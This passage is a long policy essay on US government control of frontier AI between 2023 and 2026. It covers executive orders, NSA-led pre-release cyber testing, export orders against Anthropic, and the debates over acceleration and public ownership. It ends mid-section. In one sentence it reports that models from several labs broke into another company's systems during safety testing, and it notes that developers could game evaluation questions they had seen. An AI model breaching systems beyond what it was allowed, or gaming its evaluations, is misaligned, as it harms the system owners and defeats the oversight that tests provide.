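# Government control of frontier AI in the United States: acceleration, security regulation and public ownership

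## What government control of frontier AI means, and how US policy changed from 2023 to 2026

Government control of frontier AI means a state testing, restricting, directing or owning the most capable AI models and the computing behind them. The United States was late to do most of these things. In 2023 President Biden required the largest developers to report on their work. President Trump cancelled that requirement in January 2025, and for about a year federal policy was to remove obstacles to the industry. Between February and June 2026, his administration declared one leading developer a security risk, set up government testing of new models before release, and barred foreigners from two commercial models.

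### Models, compute and weights

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, so a model at the frontier now may be ordinary a year later. Developers build such models by deep learning, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. The model is a network of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection between two units is a number called a weight. During training, the developer runs huge quantities of text, images or code through the network, and whenever the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the error smaller. Nobody writes the model's rules by hand. Training produces a very long list of weights, and anyone who has that list can run the model.

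All this adjusting takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and the processing power used for it is called compute. More compute has consistently produced better models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with training costs rising 3.5-fold a year. The work needs specialised chips, and a frontier project uses tens to hundreds of thousands of them. Nvidia's H100, the flagship chip of 2022, cost $34,000 at release, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). At that price, a hundred thousand H100s cost $3.4 billion, excluding buildings and electricity. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all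 of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026).

These sums matter for government because they keep the number of frontier developers small. A state can also find and count chips and buildings far more easily than it can inspect code. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading AI chips, mainly in Taiwan, and the largest known AI data centre, in Memphis, Tennessee, has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100s.

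A developer with a finished model can sell access to it or publish the weights. If it sells access, the weights stay on its servers and customers send requests over the internet. The developer can watch for misuse, quickly tighten safeguards, ban a customer or switch the model off, and a government can order it to do any of these things. A model with published weights is called open-weight, and anyone with enough compute can download and run it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that developers cannot recall such a model, and that users can more easily remove its safeguards and run it where nobody is monitoring. In November 2025 an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If that gap holds, a control that relies only on the developer's servers will work for less than a year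 at any given level of capability, unless the state also restricts publication.

### Forms of control, from weakest to strongest

Voluntary testing is the lightest form of government control. The developer gives the government access to a model, and officials test it for dangerous abilities. Officials can warn about what they find, but they cannot block the model's release. The company keeps control of the model, decides when to release it and can stop cooperating. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements of this kind with the federal standards agency, covering access before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

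The government is also a large customer, and its contracts can specify what a model must do, how the supplier must secure it, and which uses the supplier may not prohibit. In a memorandum of 5 June 2026 on national security uses of AI, Trump told the agencies concerned to ensure that the systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A company that dislikes a contract's terms can turn it down and sell to other customers.

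Export licensing applies even to companies with no government contract. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to require a licence before a company sends controlled goods or technology abroad. Commerce can publish a rule for a whole industry or send an is-informed letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for a named item. The law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export". These controls legally leave the company with its model and its American customers, but in practice they can lead it to withdraw the model altogether. When the government barred all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models in June 2026, Anthropic took both offline.

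The government can blacklist a company by designating it a supply-chain risk, which is a finding that the supplier endangers national security. The designation bars the company from some or all federal work. It keeps its models and can still sell to private customers, although those that depend on federal contracts may drop it.

Under preclearance, a developer would need government approval before releasing a model, much as a drug company needs approval before selling a new medicine. The government could delay or refuse a release, but the company would keep its ownership and profits. No federal law requires preclearance for AI models. Trump's June 2026 order on model testing, Executive Order 14409, states that its testing provisions do not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence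 Innovation and Security*, 2026).

Shareholding makes the state a part owner of the company, with power that depends on the kind and size of its stake. Non-voting shares give it little beyond dividends, while a large voting stake can let it decide who sits on the board. A golden share, which may be tiny or nominal, carries a veto over specified decisions, such as a sale to a foreign buyer. The government might hold its shares directly or through a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned fund that invests for the public. Managers still run the company, and the other shareholders keep their part of the profits.

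Under full nationalisation, the state takes over the whole company, including its model weights, its data centres and the authority to direct its staff. The owners would keep no stake, but the government would have to pay them, because the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires just compensation for private property taken for public use.

This ordering ranks measures by how much formal authority passes to the state, which is a poor guide to how much they hurt a company. A private export letter can wipe out a company's orders in an afternoon, which a minority stake cannot do. Even the 2026 testing scheme, at the weak end of the scale, is partly compulsory. Developers may decline to hand over a model, but they cannot opt out of the government's assessment of whether it is dangerous, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the scheme a "de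 facto" licensing system. That description has some merit, because a company that has watched a competitor lose two products to an unpublished order has a strong reason to volunteer. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress examine how that episode affects industry compliance.

### The agencies

The United States has no single AI regulator. Seven bodies do most of the work.

- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the Pentagon's code-breaking and electronic intelligence service. Its director decides which models pass a classified threshold of cyber capability and so become "covered frontier models". A top official there wants access to "all" AI models, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*.
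- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and can issue directives that bind other agencies.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department, writes technical standards. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, founded as the AI Safety Institute, tests models by agreement with their developers.
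- The Bureau of Industry and Security, also in Commerce, runs export licensing.
- The Treasury leads a clearinghouse, set up under the June 2026 order, in which agencies and companies coordinate the finding and patching of software flaws.
- The Department of Defense, or Pentagon, which the administration also calls the Department of War, buys AI for the armed forces and can designate a supplier a supply-chain risk.
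- The Energy Department runs the national laboratories and looks after the nuclear arsenal. Biden gave it the job of building tools to test whether models could help create nuclear, chemical or biological threats.

Whether NIST or the NSA should lead is disputed, because NIST publishes its methods and the NSA classifies its own. In 2023 Commerce collected the developers' reports and NIST wrote the guidance on testing. The 2026 order gives the NSA's director the power to decide which models the scheme covers, and it does not name NIST among the bodies the director must consult on that decision.

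### From Executive Order 14110 to the September 2026 accord

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its strongest part relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing, or intended to develop, a powerful general model with possible military uses (Federal Register, 2023). The company had to describe its training plans and the security around them, who owned and held the model's weights, and how it protected those weights. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do harmful things, such as help with biological weapons or with breaking into software.

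Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report them if the machines sat in one data centre on a fast network and could in theory perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. A cluster of that size running at its theoretical maximum would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a million seconds, or a little under twelve days, but real clusters run well below their maximum and would need longer. Biden also told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

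A compute threshold is easy to measure, and a developer knows before training starts whether it will cross it. But if frontier training runs grow fivefold a year, they become 125 times larger in three years, so a fixed threshold that once covered only the biggest projects ends up covering ordinary ones. The section also only required developers to report, and gave no official the power to delay or stop a model.

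Because the scheme rested on an executive order, another president could revoke it. Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which he issued three days later, made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend or rescind any action that conflicted with the new policy. In May 2025 Commerce announced that it would also rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, Biden's worldwide export regime for AI. In December Trump directed the head of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws (Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents,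 2025).

The deregulation of 2025 was partial. The federal government stopped asserting a right to know what American developers were training, but it kept controls on chip sales to China throughout the year. The administration tightened those controls in April and loosened them later.

Alarm over a new model revived that claim in a different form in spring 2026. In April Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos Preview, which could find highly complicated software flaws and work out how to exploit them. It had found thousands of flaws by early June, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). This skill helps both defenders who want to patch a system and attackers who want to break into it, and Anthropic said the model was too dangerous for public release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, says Mythos partly inspired an order that Trump was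 due to sign in May but postponed. Under the draft, the government would have asked developers for access up to 90 days before release. Executive Order 14409, the version Trump signed on 2 June, shortened that maximum to 30 days.

Biden's order applied to models based on the size of their training run, made reporting compulsory and covered a wide range of dangers. Trump's order applies to models based on their measured hacking ability, makes cooperation voluntary for developers and deals almost entirely with cyber risk. The Congressional Research Service describes this as a shift from AI safety, which includes whether a model acts on human values, to AI security.

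Ten days after the signing, the government issued the export order against Anthropic, which the Department of War had already designated a supply-chain risk in February. The government has not published the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the 2018 export law as the most likely basis and calls the order's breadth unprecedented. The White House settled the terms of the testing scheme in August but had still not released them in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

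On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, signed a one-page accord with Trump that provides for outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Trump called it "morally binding", which means that no court can enforce it.

### The positions

Six positions on the state's proper role emerged over these three years. Advocates of speed want the federal government to stay out of model development and to stop the states from regulating it. Supporters of security review want intelligence agencies to examine powerful models before the public gets them. The Pentagon's leaders argue that a company that sells to the armed forces has no say in how they lawfully use its product. Others want Congress to set the rules by statute and civilian agencies to apply them. Public ownership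 has drawn an unusual mix of supporters, with the president, a leading AI company and a socialist senator each backing some form of government or public shareholding. Supporters of a single national project want the government to pool compute, staff and secrets and build the most advanced AI itself.

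## The case for speed: keep the state out of model development

Acceleration was federal policy for most of 2025, and later documents with a different purpose still use its language. In his June 2026 order on model testing, for example, Trump credited American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The fullest statements of the position are the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) and its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), a list of requests to Congress.

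The best-known advocate of keeping the state out of model development is David Sacks, an investor who was the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. Sacks has a financial interest in the industry. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile by a campaign group, lists the AI coding company Replit and the defence contractor Anduril among his firm's investments.

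The argument has five premises: a country that leads in AI gains a lasting economic and military advantage; keeping the lead depends on speed; government review and licensing slow development; officials judge models less well than the people who build them; and a state that directs AI is more dangerous than companies that compete to sell it. Someone who cared only about national strength could accept a government review if it was quick and expert. The worry about state power rules out even that, because a government that handles AI skilfully can also abuse it more effectively.

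### Why a lead would last

The Action Plan likens AI to the space race. It predicts that the country with the largest "AI ecosystem", meaning chips, models and the applications built on them, will set global standards and gain economically and militarily. Sacks explained the reasoning to Hugh Hewitt, a conservative radio host, by comparing AI to an app store. The platform with the most apps or developers creates "powerful lock in", he argued, so a country that falls behind will find it "hard to catch up". For the same reason, the administration wants to sell American chips and models to allies before China sells them its own.

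Leading in models may matter less than this suggests. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that the United States and China, though ahead at the frontier, will not necessarily benefit most economically. The White House partly agrees, since its plan describes the current bottleneck as slow adoption in large organisations such as hospitals, rather than a shortage of models. An accelerationist can reply that the plan therefore promotes adoption and exports alongside development. But if slow adoption is the bottleneck, delaying a new model by a month does little economic harm. The app-store comparison also fits chips better than models, because a business that rents a model over the internet can probably change supplier more easily than one that has built a data centre around a single maker's chips.

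### Speed and theft

The plan calls on the United States to innovate "faster and more comprehensively than our competitors". At its launch, Sacks called the consequences of losing the race "unthinkable" (Fortune, 2025). By May 2026 he was also making a domestic case, saying, "Stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy" (Bove, 2026).

Developing AI faster helps a country only if it can keep its models from being stolen. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of the training run without paying for it, and the faster American companies move, the more valuable their weights are to steal. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to senior officials in June 2026 about protecting weights from China and other adversaries, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026).

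Accelerationists can fairly answer that the Action Plan already directs defence and homeland security officials to help developers guard against hackers and disloyal staff, and that a government review before release would not stop a thief from copying the weights from a company's servers. But the help is voluntary. A company that skimps on security keeps all the savings, while the country shares the loss if a rival state steals the model. That gives the government some reason to require good security even if it does not regulate releases.

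### What review costs

Review takes time, and it costs money that small companies can spare less easily than large ones. In a February 2025 speech in Paris, which the plan quotes, Vice President Vance said onerous rules would "unfairly benefit incumbents" and mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". The March 2026 framework accordingly asks Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI. Existing regulators would handle AI in their own fields, industry would lead on standards, and companies could test applications under relaxed rules in "sandboxes".

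Sacks goes further, accusing Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences. *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of trying to create a DMV* (Kahn, 2026) describes the charge as regulatory capture. Sacks alleges that Anthropic stirs up fear so that the government will adopt strict rules that Anthropic can meet and its smaller competitors cannot. In November 2026 he applied the same reasoning to a proposed safety cutoff of 10<sup>25</sup> training operations. *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (EconoTimes) puts that at about a hundredth of what leading models use. It is also a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. At Epoch AI's estimated growth rate, the largest training runs passed that size almost three years ago, so the cutoff would cover many companies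 well behind the leaders.

Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a set revenue or training budget. Kahn adds that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation and that licensing need not lead to regulatory capture. An exemption answers the complaint about small companies if Congress sets the threshold high enough, and Sacks's objection to 10<sup>25</sup> is about where to set it. But exemptions don't reduce delay at the frontier, where the United States is racing China.

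Skipping review also shifts risk onto people who never agreed to it. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the patients who suffer are probably not the developer's customers. Sacks would leave such cases to product liability, the law that makes a seller pay when a defective product hurts someone. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports Sacks's view that liability and market pressure already discipline the companies, and that no approval process should replace them. Liability has advantages over licensing because it delays nothing and lets courts look at harm that happened instead of trying to predict it.

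Liability also applies only after the damage is done, and no company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns. The administration has also tried to narrow liability. The Action Plan orders a review of the Federal Trade Commission's past cases for theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation", and the White House framework would stop states from penalising a developer for a third party's unlawful use of its model, as in the attack on the hospital. States would keep their general consumer protection laws, so some claims might survive, but accelerationists cannot offer liability as the substitute for review while also shielding developers from it.

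### Who can judge a model

Developers know what data they used, run their own tests and watch the model change during training, while an official with early access sees a nearly finished product for a few weeks. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (September 2026), Sacks left safety to the developers and suggested that fears of harm were overblown, saying, "I think this is becoming a panic."

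Few people dispute that leading AI labs understand their technology better than regulators do. The Council on Foreign Relations accepts this but worries that governments will therefore miss serious weaknesses or be unprepared for a breakthrough. On that view, the knowledge gap is a reason to train officials. The administration partly agrees, and its March framework asks Congress to ensure that national security agencies have enough technical capacity "to understand frontier AI model capabilities". Developers' knowledge is also limited. The Action Plan describes the inner workings of frontier systems as "poorly understood" and notes that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output.

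The most awkward evidence against leaving judgement to the companies comes from their own people. Amodei told an interviewer in November 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies" (Fortune, 2025). Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, wrote in September 2026 that the industry understands the potential risks and is moving ahead anyway (PBS News Hour, *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks*, 2026). The same week, OpenAI's chief scientist warned that nobody is prepared for rising machine intelligence (Good Morning America, *Insiders' new AI warning*, 2026). These warnings suggest that a company can know about a danger and still have commercial reasons to press on, though they don't show that an official would judge a model better.

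Sacks replied to Anthropic and OpenAI that month that they are the frontier, so if they fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, they can agree not to build it. He told them to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". His proposal is a good test of the labs' sincerity, which any lab can pass by slowing down alone. But it would make poor safety policy, because a lab that slows down alone loses customers and staff to the ones that don't, and any lab can break an agreement with its competitors.

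### The argument from liberty

In June 2026 Sacks warned that nationalising AI companies would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that had already begun. *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026) quotes his response to Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for 50 per cent government ownership of the companies. Sacks argued that conservatives who fear a central bank digital currency, which could let the state watch and block electronic payments, should fear a central government AI more. He said it would have "even more totalistic power" over what people know, decide and do.

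Sacks argued that if people get their facts from AI, whoever controls it can "curate reality" and rewrite history. If public agencies run on it, that controller can also watch citizens and make their benefits depend on approved behaviour. A government that owned the dominant system would have both powers as well as its police and courts. He concluded that beating China would not count as winning the race if the United States then acquired a Chinese-style social credit system.

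That is a claim about liberty, and it would hold even if state control made AI better and cheaper. It also limits the argument from competition with China, since it implies that beating a rival does not justify every means. Sacks was making this argument before the Sanders debate. When the Action Plan came out in July 2025, he said in a White House (2025) release that the country must "avoid Orwellian uses of AI". The March framework asks Congress to stop federal officials from coercing AI providers to "ban, compel, or alter content" for partisan reasons, and to give Americans a way to seek redress when agencies try to censor what an AI platform tells them.

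He proposes competition instead. In August 2025 he described a market with several large developers, many start-ups building specialised products, and open-source models as a check on monopoly, according to Fortune (2025). Users who distrust one company's model could then switch to another, an option they don't have with a government.

The safeguard depends on there being enough companies, and the cost of compute keeps that number small. Amodei himself says that open models only partly spread power, because anyone who runs them still needs the machines. The administration has itself intervened in model design. The Action Plan restricts federal contracts to language models that are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias", which leaves officials to decide what counts as objective. Sorelle Friedler, writing for Brookings, calls this a plan to interfere with private companies' decisions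 about speech. Accelerationists can rightly reply that a buyer may choose what it buys, and that a company can sell a different model to everyone else. But a developer that wants the government as a customer may well find it simpler to train one model that meets the government's requirements.

A week after Sacks warned about what the government would do as an owner, it barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, though it owned no share in the company. In Reuters' *US order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism* (2026), the entrepreneur Martin Varsavsky concluded that any start-up making frontier models is now "at the mercy of the government".

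### Overriding the states

Even if Washington stayed out of model development, developers would still face the laws of fifty states. The March framework asks Congress to replace them with a "minimally burdensome national standard". States could not regulate AI development, which the framework calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and security. They also could not unduly burden the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it. They would keep their general laws against fraud and harm to children, their zoning powers over data centres, and control of their own use of AI.

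Congress has so far refused to override state AI laws. In the summer of 2025 the Senate removed a moratorium on such laws from Trump's budget bill after Senator Ted Cruz failed to win support for a compromise, Construction Dive reported. The moratorium would have lasted ten years. One version tied states' broadband money to compliance, and advocates of states' rights and children's online safety fought it, according to IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*. Republicans tried again that November, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). They also failed to get an override into the annual defence bill.

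Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. The order required the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws within 90 days and set up a task force under the attorney general to challenge them in court, according to AlgeriaTech's *Washington Draws a Line on State AI Regulation*. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges. The order also directed officials to draft legislation (DLA Piper, 2026), which led to the March framework. The framework's exceptions for children, fraud and zoning look like concessions to the people who had defeated the moratorium.

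A bipartisan draft followed in June 2026, from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It offered accelerationists a three-year suspension of state laws on AI development in exchange for federal inspection of the leading labs. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have faced audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

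### How acceleration divides Republicans

Accelerationists agree that Washington should override state AI laws, but they disagree about what else it should do. Some want Congress to do little else, leaving companies to set their own pace and courts to deal with harm. Sacks's position of September 2026 comes close to this, and free-market groups such as the R Street Institute support the override.

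Others want the government to do a great deal to help build AI, provided that it does not supervise development. Under the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), reproduced in full in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, the federal government would exempt many data centres from lengthy environmental review and open federal land to them and their power plants. It would keep existing power stations from closing too early, connect new nuclear and geothermal plants, and continue to fund chip factories. Federal lenders would help arrange exports. But the plan also includes some oversight, as the Commerce Department's testing centre would evaluate frontier models for security risks in partnership with their developers.

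These two aims conflict more than the plan acknowledges. The government can put pressure on a company that depends on federal land, permits and loans, and that dependence is an early form of the fusion Sacks warned about. He was one of the plan's three signatories. On the day he published his warning, Trump told reporters about a possible "partnership" in which the public would receive "pieces" of the AI companies. In the post that Gizmodo reproduced, Sacks conceded that Sanders's idea "resonates, including with many on the right".

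Other Republicans are not accelerationists. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee released a rival draft bill two days before the March framework. According to Alston & Bird, it shares most of the White House's priorities but differs on copyright and developers' liability. It would also repeal Section 230, which shields websites from lawsuits over what their users post. Banks, in his letter about stolen weights, also raised the difficulty of keeping systems that automate AI research under human control, a safety argument that accelerationists usually hear from Democrats and the labs.

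Resistance to regulation is still strong in Washington. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic when he appealed to Congress again in late 2026. But Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the change. Any federal override of those laws will now need Democratic votes, which the audits in the June draft were not enough to win.

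## The case for security review by intelligence agencies

Supporters of security review argue that some models are now dangerous enough for the government to examine before anyone outside the developer uses them, and that the examiners should come from the agencies that know most about hacking. They object to relying on liability because a lawsuit after a cyberattack does little for a hospital whose computers are already locked. Trump adopted a version of this position in Executive Order 14409, but he let developers refuse review.

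### Why intelligence agencies should see a model first

Some models can now do much of a skilled hacker's work. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic rates its Mythos 5 model above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, the first of its models to reach that level. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step, if it has the right tools and access. Someone with enough compute can run many copies of a model at once and so attack more targets than a human expert, who can attack only a few at a time.

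Developers gain from making their products sound powerful, so their own ratings deserve some suspicion, but other evidence is embarrassing to them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that by early August Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each disclosed that one of their models broke into another company's systems during safety testing.

The harm a model could do by hacking depends on which systems it can break into, and much of that information is secret. The NSA is in a position to know which software the armed forces depend on, which foreign hackers are active and which unpatched flaws they already use, and it can check a model's discoveries against that knowledge. A civilian tester can count the flaws a model finds in sample software, but probably can't tell whether one of them would give access to a weapons system. Secret tests are also harder to game,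 because developers can't train a model on questions they haven't seen.

This part of the case is weaker than the evidence about hacking skill, because the developers noticed the danger themselves. Anthropic chose to hold back Mythos Preview, and OpenAI itself rated Astra. Classified knowledge seems more useful for judging how serious a known danger is than for spotting new ones.

The last part of the argument is that review can give defenders a model before attackers get it. A bank with early access can fix its security flaws before a thief finds them. Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with 150 organisations and experts in cyber defence for this reason, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). A government can extend the same help to places that a company might overlook, and Trump's order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local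 utilities. The head start lasts only until attackers get a comparable model. Open-weight models are less than a year behind, which favours a short review and quick patching over a long ban.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to build a classified benchmark that tests how well a model can hack. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy from the White House, as well as the president's science adviser and the director of NIST. The NSA's director then decides the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", but must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials.

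The same section directed the agencies to work with developers to design a voluntary framework. The framework lets a developer ask whether a model in development is covered and give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The developer can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", the organisations that will use the model early to strengthen critical infrastructure defences.

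In the text published in the Federal Register, the government's access period of up to 30 days comes before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", and public release comes later still. News reports often get this wrong. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) and the German broadcaster DW both described the period as the 30 days before public release. Trump set no length for the partner stage, so a developer that follows the whole process could wait well over 30 days before selling its model to everyone. It could also wait less, since 30 days is a maximum.

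Section 2 of the order gave the Treasury 30 days to work with the NSA, CISA, the AI industry and the operators of critical infrastructure to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. If several agencies and companies scan the same software with powerful models, they will find many of the same flaws and overwhelm its maintainers with duplicate reports. The clearinghouse is supposed to divide up the scanning, confirm which flaws are real and decide which patches to send out first. Funding is a problem, because the order relies on existing funds and the Treasury did not specifically request money for the clearinghouse in the 2027 financial year, as the Congressional Research Service noted.

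Section 3(c), the clause on licensing, is weaker than it seems. It begins "Nothing in this section", so it limits only what officials can do under section 3. Section 5 preserves the powers other laws give federal agencies, which left the Commerce Department free to use export controls against Anthropic ten days later. Section 5 also gives no one a right to enforce the order in court, so if officials kept a model for 60 days, its developer could not sue them under the order.

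### Why 90 days became 30

Trump called off the signing hours before the ceremony, on 21 May according to Tech Jacks Solutions. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the draft and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Breaking Defense wrote that Sacks had reportedly led the opposition to the original wording. When the revised order came out, Sacks called the change from 90 days to 30 "a game changer" because it let the labs comply "without delaying new model releases".

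Sacks is right only if the government's review runs alongside work the developer would be doing anyway, such as its own final safety tests. Officials later encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, when less of that work remains. His claim also ignores the time that trusted partners need. A 30-day review still burdens a developer less than a 90-day one, but it leaves less time to examine the model, and the Congressional Research Service warns that it may be too short to identify the risks.

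### Memorandum 11

Three days after the order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which is mainly about the government's own use of AI. It directs the military and intelligence agencies to work with industry so that the most advanced models become "broadly available to national security professionals". It also tells the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to help companies secure their data centres and AI technology. According to the Congressional Research Service, this could include shared intelligence, joint testing and research, and technical support. The agencies are to guard against foreign adversaries, according to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

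Like the security help in the Action Plan, this help is voluntary, so a careless developer can stay careless.

Together, the order and the memorandum make the intelligence agencies examiners, customers and guards of the same few companies. An agency that uses a model every day learns what it can do, which is an advantage, but an agency that badly wants to use a model has a reason to pass it quickly. The NSA has a further conflict because it also gathers intelligence by breaking into foreign systems, and a flaw is useful for that only while it remains unpatched. The order has no rule about which flaws the NSA must report to the clearinghouse when it finds them.

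### A model's path through the process

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described some of the framework that officials completed in August. Combined with the order, it gives a new model roughly this path:

1. The developer asks the government whether its model is covered. The NSA may also make that judgement without an invitation, using a benchmark that a developer "can't see or contest", as Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, wrote in a post on X that Breaking Defense quoted.
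2. The NSA measures the model's hacking ability with the classified benchmark and compares the result with the threshold. Officials share the assessment with the developer only "as appropriate".
3. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government a nearly final version for up to 30 days. The model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of everyone who does. Officials from several agencies take part in the review.
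4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners, who use the model to look for flaws in important systems.
5. The clearinghouse confirms the flaws, ranks them and coordinates the patches.
6. The developer releases the model to the public.

The order has no procedure for responding if the examiners find something alarming. They cannot forbid the release under section 3. They can ask the developer to delay it or limit who gets the model, but if the developer refuses, the government has to find another law to use.

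The process also creates a new risk, according to the Congressional Research Service, because hackers may target federal systems that hold sensitive details of several companies' models along with data on cyber threats. The secure storage and the logs reduce that risk but can't remove it.

### What the White House withheld

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. A White House official defended withholding it by saying that unclassified information need not be "broadcast" to everyone.

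On 4 August staff went through the document with selected companies. According to Axios, it defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either quality. The order, by contrast, refers only to cyber capability and does not exempt open-weight models. Several days later companies still had basic questions, including how to approach the government, how long a review would take and who would have access to their models (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). Outsiders did not know who the trusted partners were or whether they would include foreign governments.

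The exception for open-weight models is hard to reconcile with the security argument. An early review would do the most good for these models, because nobody can recall published weights. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models. He is surely right that Chinese labs won't volunteer. But American developers publish weights too, and officials could ask them to take part. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that the officials told industry they were considering this.

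In September, a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner listed the questions it left open.

### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

In late June, about five weeks before the deadline for the framework, the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

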